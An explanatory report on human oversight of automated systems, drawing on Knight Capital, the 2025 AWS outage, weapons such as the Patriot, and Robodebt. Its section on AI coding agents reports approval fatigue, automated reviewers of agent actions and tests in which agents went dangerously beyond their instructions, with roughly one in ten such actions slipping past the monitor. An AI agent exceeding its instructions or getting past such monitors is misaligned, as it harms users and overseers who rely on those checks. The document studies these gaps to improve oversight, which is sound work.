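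Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly records that a claimant has found a job. On day 0 it sends her notice that her payments will stop on day 21. Her complaint arrives on day 5. A caseworker reads it on day 12 and corrects the record on day 15, six days before the payments were due to stop.

The complaint lay unread for seven of those fifteen days. If the backlog grew by another week, the caseworker would finish on day 22, one day after the payments stopped, even while working just as fast. Reading complaints sooner could save the agency more time than urging caseworkers to hurry.

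Averages can hide this kind of failure. If half of all corrections take 15 days and the other half take 25, half of the claimants lose their payments, even though the average of 20 days looks just about acceptable. The agency should also consider people who never complain, perhaps because they never see the message, like many of those accused in Michigan. They may find out only when the money doesn't arrive.

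Now suppose the agency also claims the woman has been overpaid and takes the money from her bank account on day 0. The caseworker still corrects the record on day 15, but by then she has been without the money for fifteen days. The caseworker can no longer prevent harm, but can help repair it by refunding her. If she had savings, that may be enough. If her rent was due on day 3, the refund may come after a late fee or the start of eviction proceedings. The time to irreversible harm therefore depends partly on how much slack the claimant has, which the agency may not know.

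Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, makes a similar distinction between slow and fast uses of AI. When courts use algorithms to help with sentencing, they act on the results slowly, so people have some chance to spot errors or test for bias. He doubts that a human on the loop is always viable where systems interact at very high speed, as in automated trading.

### Knight Capital

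On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives these findings by the market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. An old function called Power Peg was still on the router's servers, although Knight had stopped using it in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

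In late July 2012, Knight installed new software to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The flag that used to switch on Power Peg now switched on the new software. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

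Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but diagnosing the problem was much harder. The monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares were going into an account that held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. The router went on trading while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse because those servers then started using Power Peg too.

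Disconnecting the router did not require a full diagnosis. When someone can stop a process safely, the time condition is easier to meet because they can look for the cause afterwards. But Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Even a quick human decision would have been expensive. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, if someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would still have held over $700 million in unwanted positions. The account had a $2 million limit, which the positions would have passed in about one second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that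 could stop the orders.

Knight's staff had a much better opportunity earlier that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, so for almost an hour and a half the process was loose enough for someone to fix the problem before those millions of trades began. Nobody acted on the messages, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. We cannot know whether staff would have worked out what the messages meant if they had read them, but they would have had time to try.

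### The AWS outage of October 2025

The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, also began too quickly for anyone to prevent it, but people were essential to the recovery. It began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and affected data centres in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how automation caused the outage and where engineers had to step in.

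DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a computer first looks up the database's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. AWS updates these addresses automatically. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, apply the plans, so that the work can continue if one copy fails.

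That night, one Enactor fell far behind. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it installed the plan, it was replacing a newer one. Another Enactor, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the old plan that had just been installed. DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any servers, and customers immediately became unable to make new connections. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented all three Enactors from installing another plan.

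The AWS engineer Craig Howard later described the response in a talk, transcribed automatically in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The responsible team received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Many of their repair tools relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken. The plans' long, random identifiers worked for machines but were hard for tired people to tell apart in the middle of the night.

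Restoring the database did not end the outage, because other automated systems had failed in the meantime.

| | What the automation did | What engineers did | Recovery (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Database addresses** | Deleted the plan in use and could not install another | Identified the problem by 12:38 am and restored the addresses | 2:25 am, with all customers able to connect by 2:40 |
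| **New virtual servers** | Tried to re-register so many machines that registrations expired before it finished | Limited new requests and restarted selected machines from 4:14 am | First successes by 5:28 am, normal service at 1:50 pm |
| **Load balancers, which share out traffic** | Took working equipment out of service after misleading health checks | Turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am | Connection errors resolved after 9:36 am, automatic removal back on at 2:09 pm |

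The main outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Some customers of Redshift, another database service, had to wait until 4:05 am the next day, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

The clearest example of improvisation is the engineers' work on the virtual servers. AWS had no established procedure for this failure, and its engineers tried several remedies before one worked. Restarting machines and limiting requests are ordinary techniques, but the engineers had to work out that they would help here and apply them without making matters worse. They could take some care because virtual servers already running continued to work. Some customers could also switch to copies of their database tables in other regions.

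The engineers could not prevent the first failed connections, but they could shorten the outage. The time condition can fail for the first harm and still hold for later ones. AWS's customers may have permanently lost some sales, but they could start working again once service returned. But Knight was left with billions of dollars in positions after the trading stopped.

The Surfing Complexity blog post *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) notes that AWS had added each mechanism involved in the incident to make the system more reliable, including the extra Enactors, the clean-up of old plans and a way to return to an earlier plan. The post praises Howard for explaining what made the response difficult, but expresses regret that his lessons did not include how to make the next big failure easier to diagnose. Howard did warn against adding another alarm after every incident, because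 the team had almost missed the useful one among the others.

### Ways to loosen coupling

If people do not have enough time, designers may be able to give them more. Maas suggests reducing the coupling or opacity of AI systems where possible, or limiting their speed outside the conditions they were built for. Delays, staged release, reversible actions, separation and automatic stops can help, but each has drawbacks.

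A delay is the simplest way to make time for people to intervene. The benefits agency's 21 days' notice gives claimants a chance to complain, but the agency also keeps paying people who are no longer entitled to the money. Suppose it pays each claimant $100 a week, and 90 of every 100 decisions to stop payments are correct. Three weeks' notice then costs $27,000 in payments to those 90 people, or $2,700 for each of the ten it protects, minus anything the agency later recovers. If only half the decisions are correct, the cost falls to $300 for each person protected. Delays are therefore most worthwhile when the software makes many mistakes.

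Staged release means introducing a change to a few users or machines before the rest, so that people can find faults while the harm is small. It makes the change slower and leaves staff running two versions at once. To reveal faults, the stages must expose the system to real use. Knight installed its new software on a few servers at a time over several days, but the orders that used it did not arrive until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not reveal that staff had missed a server. After its outage, AWS installed the corrected software in one region by 24 October and in all the others by 28 October, which gave it a chance to see the software working before relying on it everywhere.

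Making actions reversible gives people time to intervene even after the software has acted. An e-mail filter that moves messages to a junk folder does less harm than one that deletes them, because the user can search the folder later. Reversibility is often easy to provide in this case, but it can be hard if an organisation has to hold money, keep old equipment or leave a decision open for months. Reversal also has to work when people need it. Knight made its losses worse by removing its new software. At AWS, the record meant to let staff return to an earlier plan helped to block the Enactors, because the software could not handle a missing plan.

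Separating the parts of a system keeps a mistake in one from quickly reaching another. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the usual minimum at 3 nautical miles near a radar antenna and 5 miles farther away. Controllers can instead keep aircraft at different heights, normally 1,000 feet apart, according to the magazine *Flying*.

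Controllers in neighbouring areas also keep their aircraft away from the boundary. Unless they have coordinated, each normally keeps aircraft near an antenna at least 1.5 miles from the boundary, and aircraft farther from the antenna at least 2.5 miles from it. Two aircraft on opposite sides are then at least 3 or 5 miles apart, even if neither controller knows what the other is doing.

The FAA allows a reduced gap of 2.5 nautical miles between aircraft approaching the same runway, under certain conditions. One is that landing aircraft spend an average of no more than 50 seconds on the runway. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers 2.5 nautical miles in 60 seconds, so the aircraft ahead would normally have left the runway about ten seconds before the next one arrived. If the aircraft ahead is slow to turn off, the controller can tell the one behind to climb away and try again.

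Wider gaps between landing aircraft reduce an airport's capacity. At 150 knots, a 5-mile gap allows 30 landings an hour, a 3-mile gap allows 50, and a 2.5-mile gap allows 60, ignoring the extra distance that small aircraft need behind large ones. A busy airport therefore has a strong reason to use the smallest gap it can, which leaves its controllers less time to intervene.

Software engineers can separate customers in a similar way. Howard explained that AWS was dividing DynamoDB into "cells", separate copies that each serve some customers. Parts of the service were already divided this way, but the system that managed its addresses was not, so one bad update affected the whole region. AWS plans to give each cell its own address management. This makes the service more complicated to run, and many customers will have to update their software before AWS can finish the change.

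An automatic stop halts a process when it passes a limit, without waiting for a person. Its main drawback is stopping work that was fine. The AWS system that removed load balancers was an automatic stop, and it removed healthy equipment when customers needed it. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity it can remove at once.

Maas warns that safeguards can also cause accidents, because they add parts that can fail or interact unexpectedly. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

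### When a safeguard should replace the person

If alert, well-prepared staff still cannot intervene in time, the organisation needs a safeguard that acts without them. Relying on a person to prevent the harm would mean counting on lucky recoveries instead of obvious protection, a mistake Perrow warned about.

People can often foresee a harm without foreseeing its cause, and that can be enough to build a safeguard. Dulac and colleagues point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Knight needed only a control that blocked new orders once its positions became too large, and it could have built one without predicting that a technician would miss one server and revive a function from 2003. It already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies. This weakens the argument for relying on people in unforeseen cases, since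 a simple limit can sometimes deal with a cause that nobody imagined.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say in *Unsafe at any AUC* that removing the danger altogether is better still. Knight could have deleted Power Peg when it stopped using it. But designers cannot remove every danger at the start. When AWS engineers modelled their address system mathematically after the outage, they found that changes made after the original design had introduced the fault. An organisation that has decided it can do without a person should therefore reconsider whenever it significantly changes the process.

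Safeguards can also fail because their designers planned for a different kind of failure. AWS built its customer support site to bypass an account system if that system stopped responding. During the outage, the account system responded with invalid information, and the site blocked legitimate customers from opening support requests for almost three hours.

For decisions that could do great damage, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend both conventional safeguards and human oversight. An automatic stop can act within a second and keep the harm from growing, giving people time to find out what went wrong and decide what to do.

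This works only if the system stops in a safe state. For Knight, that meant sending no more orders. For the benefits agency, it would mean continuing to pay people while staff checked the software, since stopping all payments would cause the harm the agency wanted to avoid.

After restoring service, AWS engineers safely froze the address system by turning off automatic updates in every region, because the same fault could have occurred anywhere. Existing addresses kept working. Staff could not add capacity as easily as usual, but Howard said they had no urgent need to. The engineers had a tested fix by 22 October and had turned the automation back on everywhere by 28 October. They had worked under time pressure in the first hours of the outage, but the freeze gave them a week to make sure the fault would not recur.

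## Choosing where in the process the person acts

A person can approve every automated decision, review selected cases, monitor the system and stop it if necessary, or hear appeals after decisions have taken effect. A person in one of these positions may be unable to see an error that is obvious from another.

| Position | What the person knows | Time available | What they can catch | How it fails |
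|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approving each decision** | The case, as the system presents it | As long as the process waits | Visible mistakes in a single case, before they do harm | There are too many cases, and the person approves them without reading |
| **Reviewing selected cases** | The case, plus whatever they have time to find out | Usually longer for each case | Mistakes in the selected cases | Other mistakes never reach the person |
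| **Watching a running system** | How the system is behaving overall | From the first visible sign until the harm is done | Large or repeated malfunctions | A single wrong decision looks normal, or the system is too fast |
| **Hearing appeals** | What happened, and the affected person's account | Often days or weeks, but after the decision takes effect | Mistakes that someone notices and contests | People do not complain, or the harm is already permanent |

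Suppose a bank uses software to block payments that look fraudulent. An employee who approves each decision can stop a mistake before it affects the customer, but only if they have something to check the decision against. *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. Its operators had to confirm its actions, which was supposed to guarantee safety. Patients still suffered severe radiation burns because the machine had software faults that the confirmation step did not reveal.

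An employee who reviews only selected payments may have time to look at a customer's history or call the customer. This is often the best point in the process for using knowledge that the software lacks, provided the right payments are selected.

An employee who watches the whole system sees totals. If the software normally blocks 30 payments an hour and suddenly blocks 900, the employee can tell that something is wrong without knowing what. Stopping a process can take less skill than correcting it. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a person may be able to recognise an error without being able to do the task as well as the machine. They also warn that people in this position may get tired or lack the courage to step in. The employee also couldn't tell from the totals if one of the usual 30 blocked payments was the deposit on someone's house.

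The buyer of the house would notice, and could ring the bank to explain. Appeals like this bring in information that no earlier reviewer had, but they reveal some mistakes more often than others. Customers complain when the bank blocks a legitimate payment, but when it lets a fraudulent one through, the victim may not find out for weeks. A bank that judged its software by complaints alone would therefore learn much more about the legitimate payments it blocked than about the fraud it missed.

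### How many reviewers the work needs

The number of people needed to review decisions is easy to estimate:

*reviewers needed = cases per hour × minutes per case ÷ 60*

Suppose the bank's software makes 2,000 decisions an hour and refers 5 percent of them, or 100 cases, to a person. If a proper review takes six minutes, the bank needs ten reviewers. If it has only two, they can spend an average of 72 seconds on each case.

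| Arrangement | Cases an hour | Reviewers | Time for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve everything** | 2,000 | 200 | 6 minutes |
| **Review 5 percent** | 100 | 10 | 6 minutes |
| **Review 5 percent, short of staff** | 100 | 2 | 72 seconds |
| **Review 1 percent** | 20 | 2 | 6 minutes |

Ten reviewers are enough only if cases arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If each reviewer works 50 minutes in the hour, the bank needs twelve.

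In 72 seconds, a reviewer can see that a payment is ten times larger than usual, but probably can't ring the customer to ask why. Reviewers at a short-staffed bank therefore have time only for the checks that software could most easily do, not for those that most need a person. If the two reviewers spend six minutes on each case, they finish 20 an hour and the queue grows by 80 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 640 cases are waiting, which would take them four more shifts to clear even if no new ones arrived.

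The bank could instead refer only 1 percent of decisions, few enough for two people to review properly. Whether this is better depends on which cases it stops referring.

### Errors that reviewers never see

Software often refers the cases with the lowest confidence scores to reviewers. Suppose that 40 of the bank's 2,000 hourly decisions are wrong, and 25 of these are among the 100 the software refers. Even perfect reviewers would miss the other 15, because the software gave those decisions high confidence scores and did not refer them. Hiring more reviewers or giving them more time would not catch these 15 errors.

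If a system refers only its doubtful cases to a person, that person never sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an experiment with image-recognition software that usually identified objects about as well as people did. Shown patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the software identified some of them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. A person would have caught these mistakes at a glance.

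The bank can reduce this problem by also referring some cases to a person regardless of confidence, such as every payment above a certain amount, so that a mistake made with high confidence cannot cost a customer their savings. This works only for dangers that the rule's writers anticipated.

The bank can also have people check a random sample of the decisions that the software did not refer. Checking 20 an hour would take two more reviewers, who would find a mistake about once every six hours. In a 40-hour week, they would find about 6 of the 600 confident mistakes. That is far too few to make sampling a useful way of correcting mistakes, but the bank would learn that they exist and roughly how common they are. If several involve customers who have recently moved abroad, the bank can start referring such customers' payments to reviewers.

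### Scharre and Danzig on weapons

Where the person acts matters greatly for weapons, which can kill people before anyone realises something is wrong. Paul Scharre and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, both wrote about this for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and came to different conclusions.

Scharre treats the person as a fail-safe. He accepts that an operator may not notice a malfunction until the weapon has hit the wrong target, but thinks the operator can still limit the damage. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a malfunctioning weapon could do before someone corrects it. This depends on how dangerous its task is, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long correction takes. If a weapon must wait for approval before each attack, one mistake need not lead straight to another. He compares the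 operator to a circuit breaker that halts trading on a stock market and says, in Perrow's terms, that the operator reduces the system's coupling.

Scharre's main example is the Patriot, an American air defence system. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The operator authorised the shot, which killed both crew members. The army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, a battery detected a missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, either not knowing or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically. It launched a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre argues that people at least regained control after each mistake, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down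 many more friendly aircraft.

Danzig has much less faith in the operator. In the summary of CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he describes keeping humans in the loop as "of little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, based partly on an interview with him, explains that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it may be too late to correct it. The operator may also be unable to see the error, because the machine supplies the information for checking its own decision. If software wrongly blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack, for example, the person deciding whether to retaliate will be considering the wrong country.

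The loss of the Tornado supports Danzig's argument. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, cites a British inquiry that found the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It argues that even operators with more experience would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. Testers had already discovered that Patriots could mistake aircraft for this kind of missile, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in the operators' training.

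Scharre's claim that people prevented further losses is plausible, since the same misidentification could easily have happened again, but nobody can know how many aircraft a fully autonomous Patriot would have hit. The second accident also weakens his case somewhat. People had put the Patriots on standby as a correction, which failed because an operator could undo it without realising.

Another of Scharre's examples suggests that what operators can see may matter more than how much time they have. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at what they believed was a Serbian radar. They had its coordinates from an operations centre, but they could also see through a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into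 an empty field. The crew had far less time than the Patriot's operators, but they had a view of the target that did not depend on the original mistake, and a simple way to act on what they saw.

Scharre asks whether a weapon is more dangerous without a person, while Danzig asks whether a person makes it safe. Both would be right about a weapon whose operator misses the first error but prevents the next ten.

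They would still have engineers build different things. Scharre's fail-safe works only if people can halt the weapon before it does much more damage, so the weapon has to wait for approval between attacks or fire slowly enough for someone to intervene. Operators need to see what it has hit, and preferably to have a physical way of disabling it. If it loses contact with them, the safest design attacks only targets that people have already approved. Scharre also wants training that makes operators exercise judgement. He praises C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, for combining software that marks no-fire areas around friendly aircraft with a person who confirms each target.

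Danzig wants designers to assume that the operator will miss the error. He recommends built-in off switches, such as the one set to shut down the Stuxnet computer worm after a certain time. He also wants designers to test for mistakes as well as enemy attacks, using "red teams" of outsiders who look for ways the system could fail, and to plan how to recover when it does. His argument implies that if designers still want the operator to catch errors, they must provide evidence from outside the system, such as images from the F-15E's camera.

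A bank could set its fraud software to stop automatically after blocking an unusual number of payments, so that someone can investigate before more customers are affected. The bank could also have reviewers phone customers instead of rereading the fraud score that caused the block.

Moving the operator from approving to watching makes the job harder. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, argues that on-the-loop supervision turns into rubber-stamping in realistic combat conditions. Scharre partly agrees, writing that a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives a passenger only "the illusion of control" in dense traffic at motorway speed, but may be useful to an attentive person in a slow car.

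### Approving and interrupting AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A single task may take hundreds of actions, so where the person acts in the process affects both how much work the agent can do and how safely it works. Most of the evidence comes from agents that write software, especially Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

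Until August 2026, Claude Code asked its users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97 percent of these requests. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Most of the action requests were probably harmless, and a careful person would have approved them too, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that users were careless.

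Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. While each tester was working with the agent, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful in their real jobs, but that doesn't explain the decline during the session as easily.

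People pay less attention when they must approve every request, because reading carefully rarely changes their answer. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. A user who takes 20 seconds to read each request spends 33 minutes a day reading and sees a dangerous one about every ten days. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both consider this "approval fatigue" a core vulnerability.

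Some programmers say they approve agents' permission requests without reading them carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

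Even an attentive user may learn little from an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but does not show what the script contains.

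Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that some Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

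People can keep paying attention after they stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for new users.

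Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, which is reasonable but uncertain. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so new users' lower interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean they are less vigilant. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, but 17 percent occurred because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

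An agent can also stop and ask for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is useful but has the same weakness as the bank's referrals, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

Anthropic and OpenAI now use a second AI system to review actions in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's use of Codex. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work without permission. The reviewing system examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

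The user therefore considers three requests instead of 720, and has good reason to take them seriously. But the user no longer sees the actions that the reviewing system wrongly approves. In OpenAI's tests, the system denied 90.3 percent of actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions, so roughly one in ten would have gone ahead. The system also never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

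Despite these gaps, automated review did much better than people in Anthropic's experiment, blocking 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still misses 11 percent. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding a person who approves every action would have raised the share blocked from 89 percent to just under 90.

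In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues report an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that users set in advance blocked fewer unauthorised actions than either individual approval or automated review. People had set most of the rules to "ask", so the agent kept asking them for approval, and they approved most of the actions they should have stopped.

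Users can also wait and check the finished work, as 52.3 percent of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey do. They can then see what the agent changed, but their attention may still fade. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in 2025, before it became part of a project. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues suspect that habit explains these changes, but they could not measure whether the agents' code had improved, and better code would also need fewer comments.

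For most tasks, asking the user about a few important choices makes more sense than asking about every action. The plan is a good place to start, since users evidently engage with plans. Some systems also let the user do more than accept or refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to the user, who can change its details or add information before it goes ahead.

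The other important moment is just before an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions on a task would need to ask about two of them. This is an average based on an AI model's classifications, and some tasks will involve many more irreversible actions, but it suggests that people would often have time to read these requests properly. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that are in use. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed goes further. When an agent proposes deleting something, this programmer asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand.

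## Giving the person authority to depart from the rules

A person can be at the right point in a process, with plenty of time, and still be unable to correct a bad decision because they lack the authority to change it. A clerk may know that the software has miscalculated a claim but find that the screen has no field for the correct amount, or that only a manager in another city may change it. Organisations often automate decisions to make them cheaper and more uniform, so they have a reason to limit staff discretion. If they limit it too far, they waste the slack in a loosely coupled system, because the clerk has time to talk to a caller but cannot act on what the caller says.

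### From the caseworker to the system designer

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), written before software took over much of officials' work, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy, because general rules leave them to decide what to do about each person. They also have too many cases for the time available, so they develop shortcuts, such as sorting people into types. Lipsky did not think this discretion was always good for the public. It lets one welfare worker overlook a missing document because a woman has fled her home, but it also lets another turn her away for being rude.

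The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis explained in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) how software had moved much of this discretion elsewhere. They distinguished three kinds of organisation.

| | What the official does | Who has most of the discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Street-level** | Judges each case, usually from a paper file | The official |
| **Screen-level** | Enters the facts and follows the software's questions and prompts | Shared between the official and the designers |
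| **System-level** | Answers enquiries and handles complaints, while the software decides | The people who turn the law into software |

Their examples included Dutch traffic fines. A camera photographs a speeding car, a computer finds the owner, and the fine goes out without a police officer considering the case. But someone still had to interpret the law. If a benefits law refers to a person's "income", a designer has to choose which records to use, what period they should cover and what happens when some are missing. A designer who misreads the word can get every similar case wrong, whereas a caseworker's mistake affects only some of them. Bovens and Zouridis thought software applied the law more evenly than officials had, but they worried about who would check the designers and how people in unusual circumstances would get fair treatment.

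### How Robodebt calculated debts

The designers of Australia's Robodebt scheme misused this power. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used the scheme to reclaim money from people who appeared to have under-reported their earnings. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, investigated the scheme and published its report in July 2023. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

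Australian law based these benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. The tax office had only a total from each employer, often for the whole year. Robodebt's software spread this total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person did not explain why, the software treated the difference as undeclared income.

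Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study. She claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the second half and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. For simplicity, assume that people can earn $200 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

1. Her employer reports that she earned $26,000 in the year.
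2. The software divides this by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight.
3. At that income, her benefit should have been $400 lower, because half of $800 is $400.
4. Over the 13 fortnights she claimed, this comes to $5,200. A 10 percent penalty raises it to $5,720.

| | Actual earnings | Earnings assumed by the software | Benefit she received | Benefit due according to the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
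| **Each fortnight at work** | $2,000 | $1,000 | None | None claimed |
| **Each fortnight of study** | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $100 |

She owes nothing. Her case resembles that of Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year, then became a student, and later challenged her debt in court.

Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earns a steady income throughout the period the employer declares. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed benefit records for the Royal Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that less than 3 percent of people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income over the year, as did only about 5 percent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit. Among people whose income varied, more than 80 percent had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

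### The checks that Robodebt removed

For years the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but only as a way to find cases to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer looked through the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide details. An officer who asked the woman in the example when she had stopped work would probably have closed her case the same day.

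Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year. Some people had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, and managers told officers to send people back to the website. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people had made contact, so the department could have expected to average most people's incomes. By late January 2017, it had averaged the incomes of 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

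The Royal Commission, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people of them. The government deliberately kept staff out of the process because the predicted savings depended on it. It expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. It eventually had to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel another $1.751 billion in debts.

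### Why the people who objected could not stop it

Many people recognised the problem. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists more than a dozen warnings. The table shows some of the most important objections to the scheme.

| When | Who objected | What they said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late 2014** | Policy staff and lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which oversaw benefits policy | Averaging did not fit the law | The proposal went to Cabinet without mentioning averaging |
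| **2016 and 2017** | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Staff were raising debts that people did not owe | Senior officials met her, but the scheme continued |
| **During the scheme** | Members of the tribunal that heard appeals | An average alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| **August 2018** | Outside solicitors | The law did not allow this use of averaging | The departments left the advice in draft |
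| **September 2019** | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | An average alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

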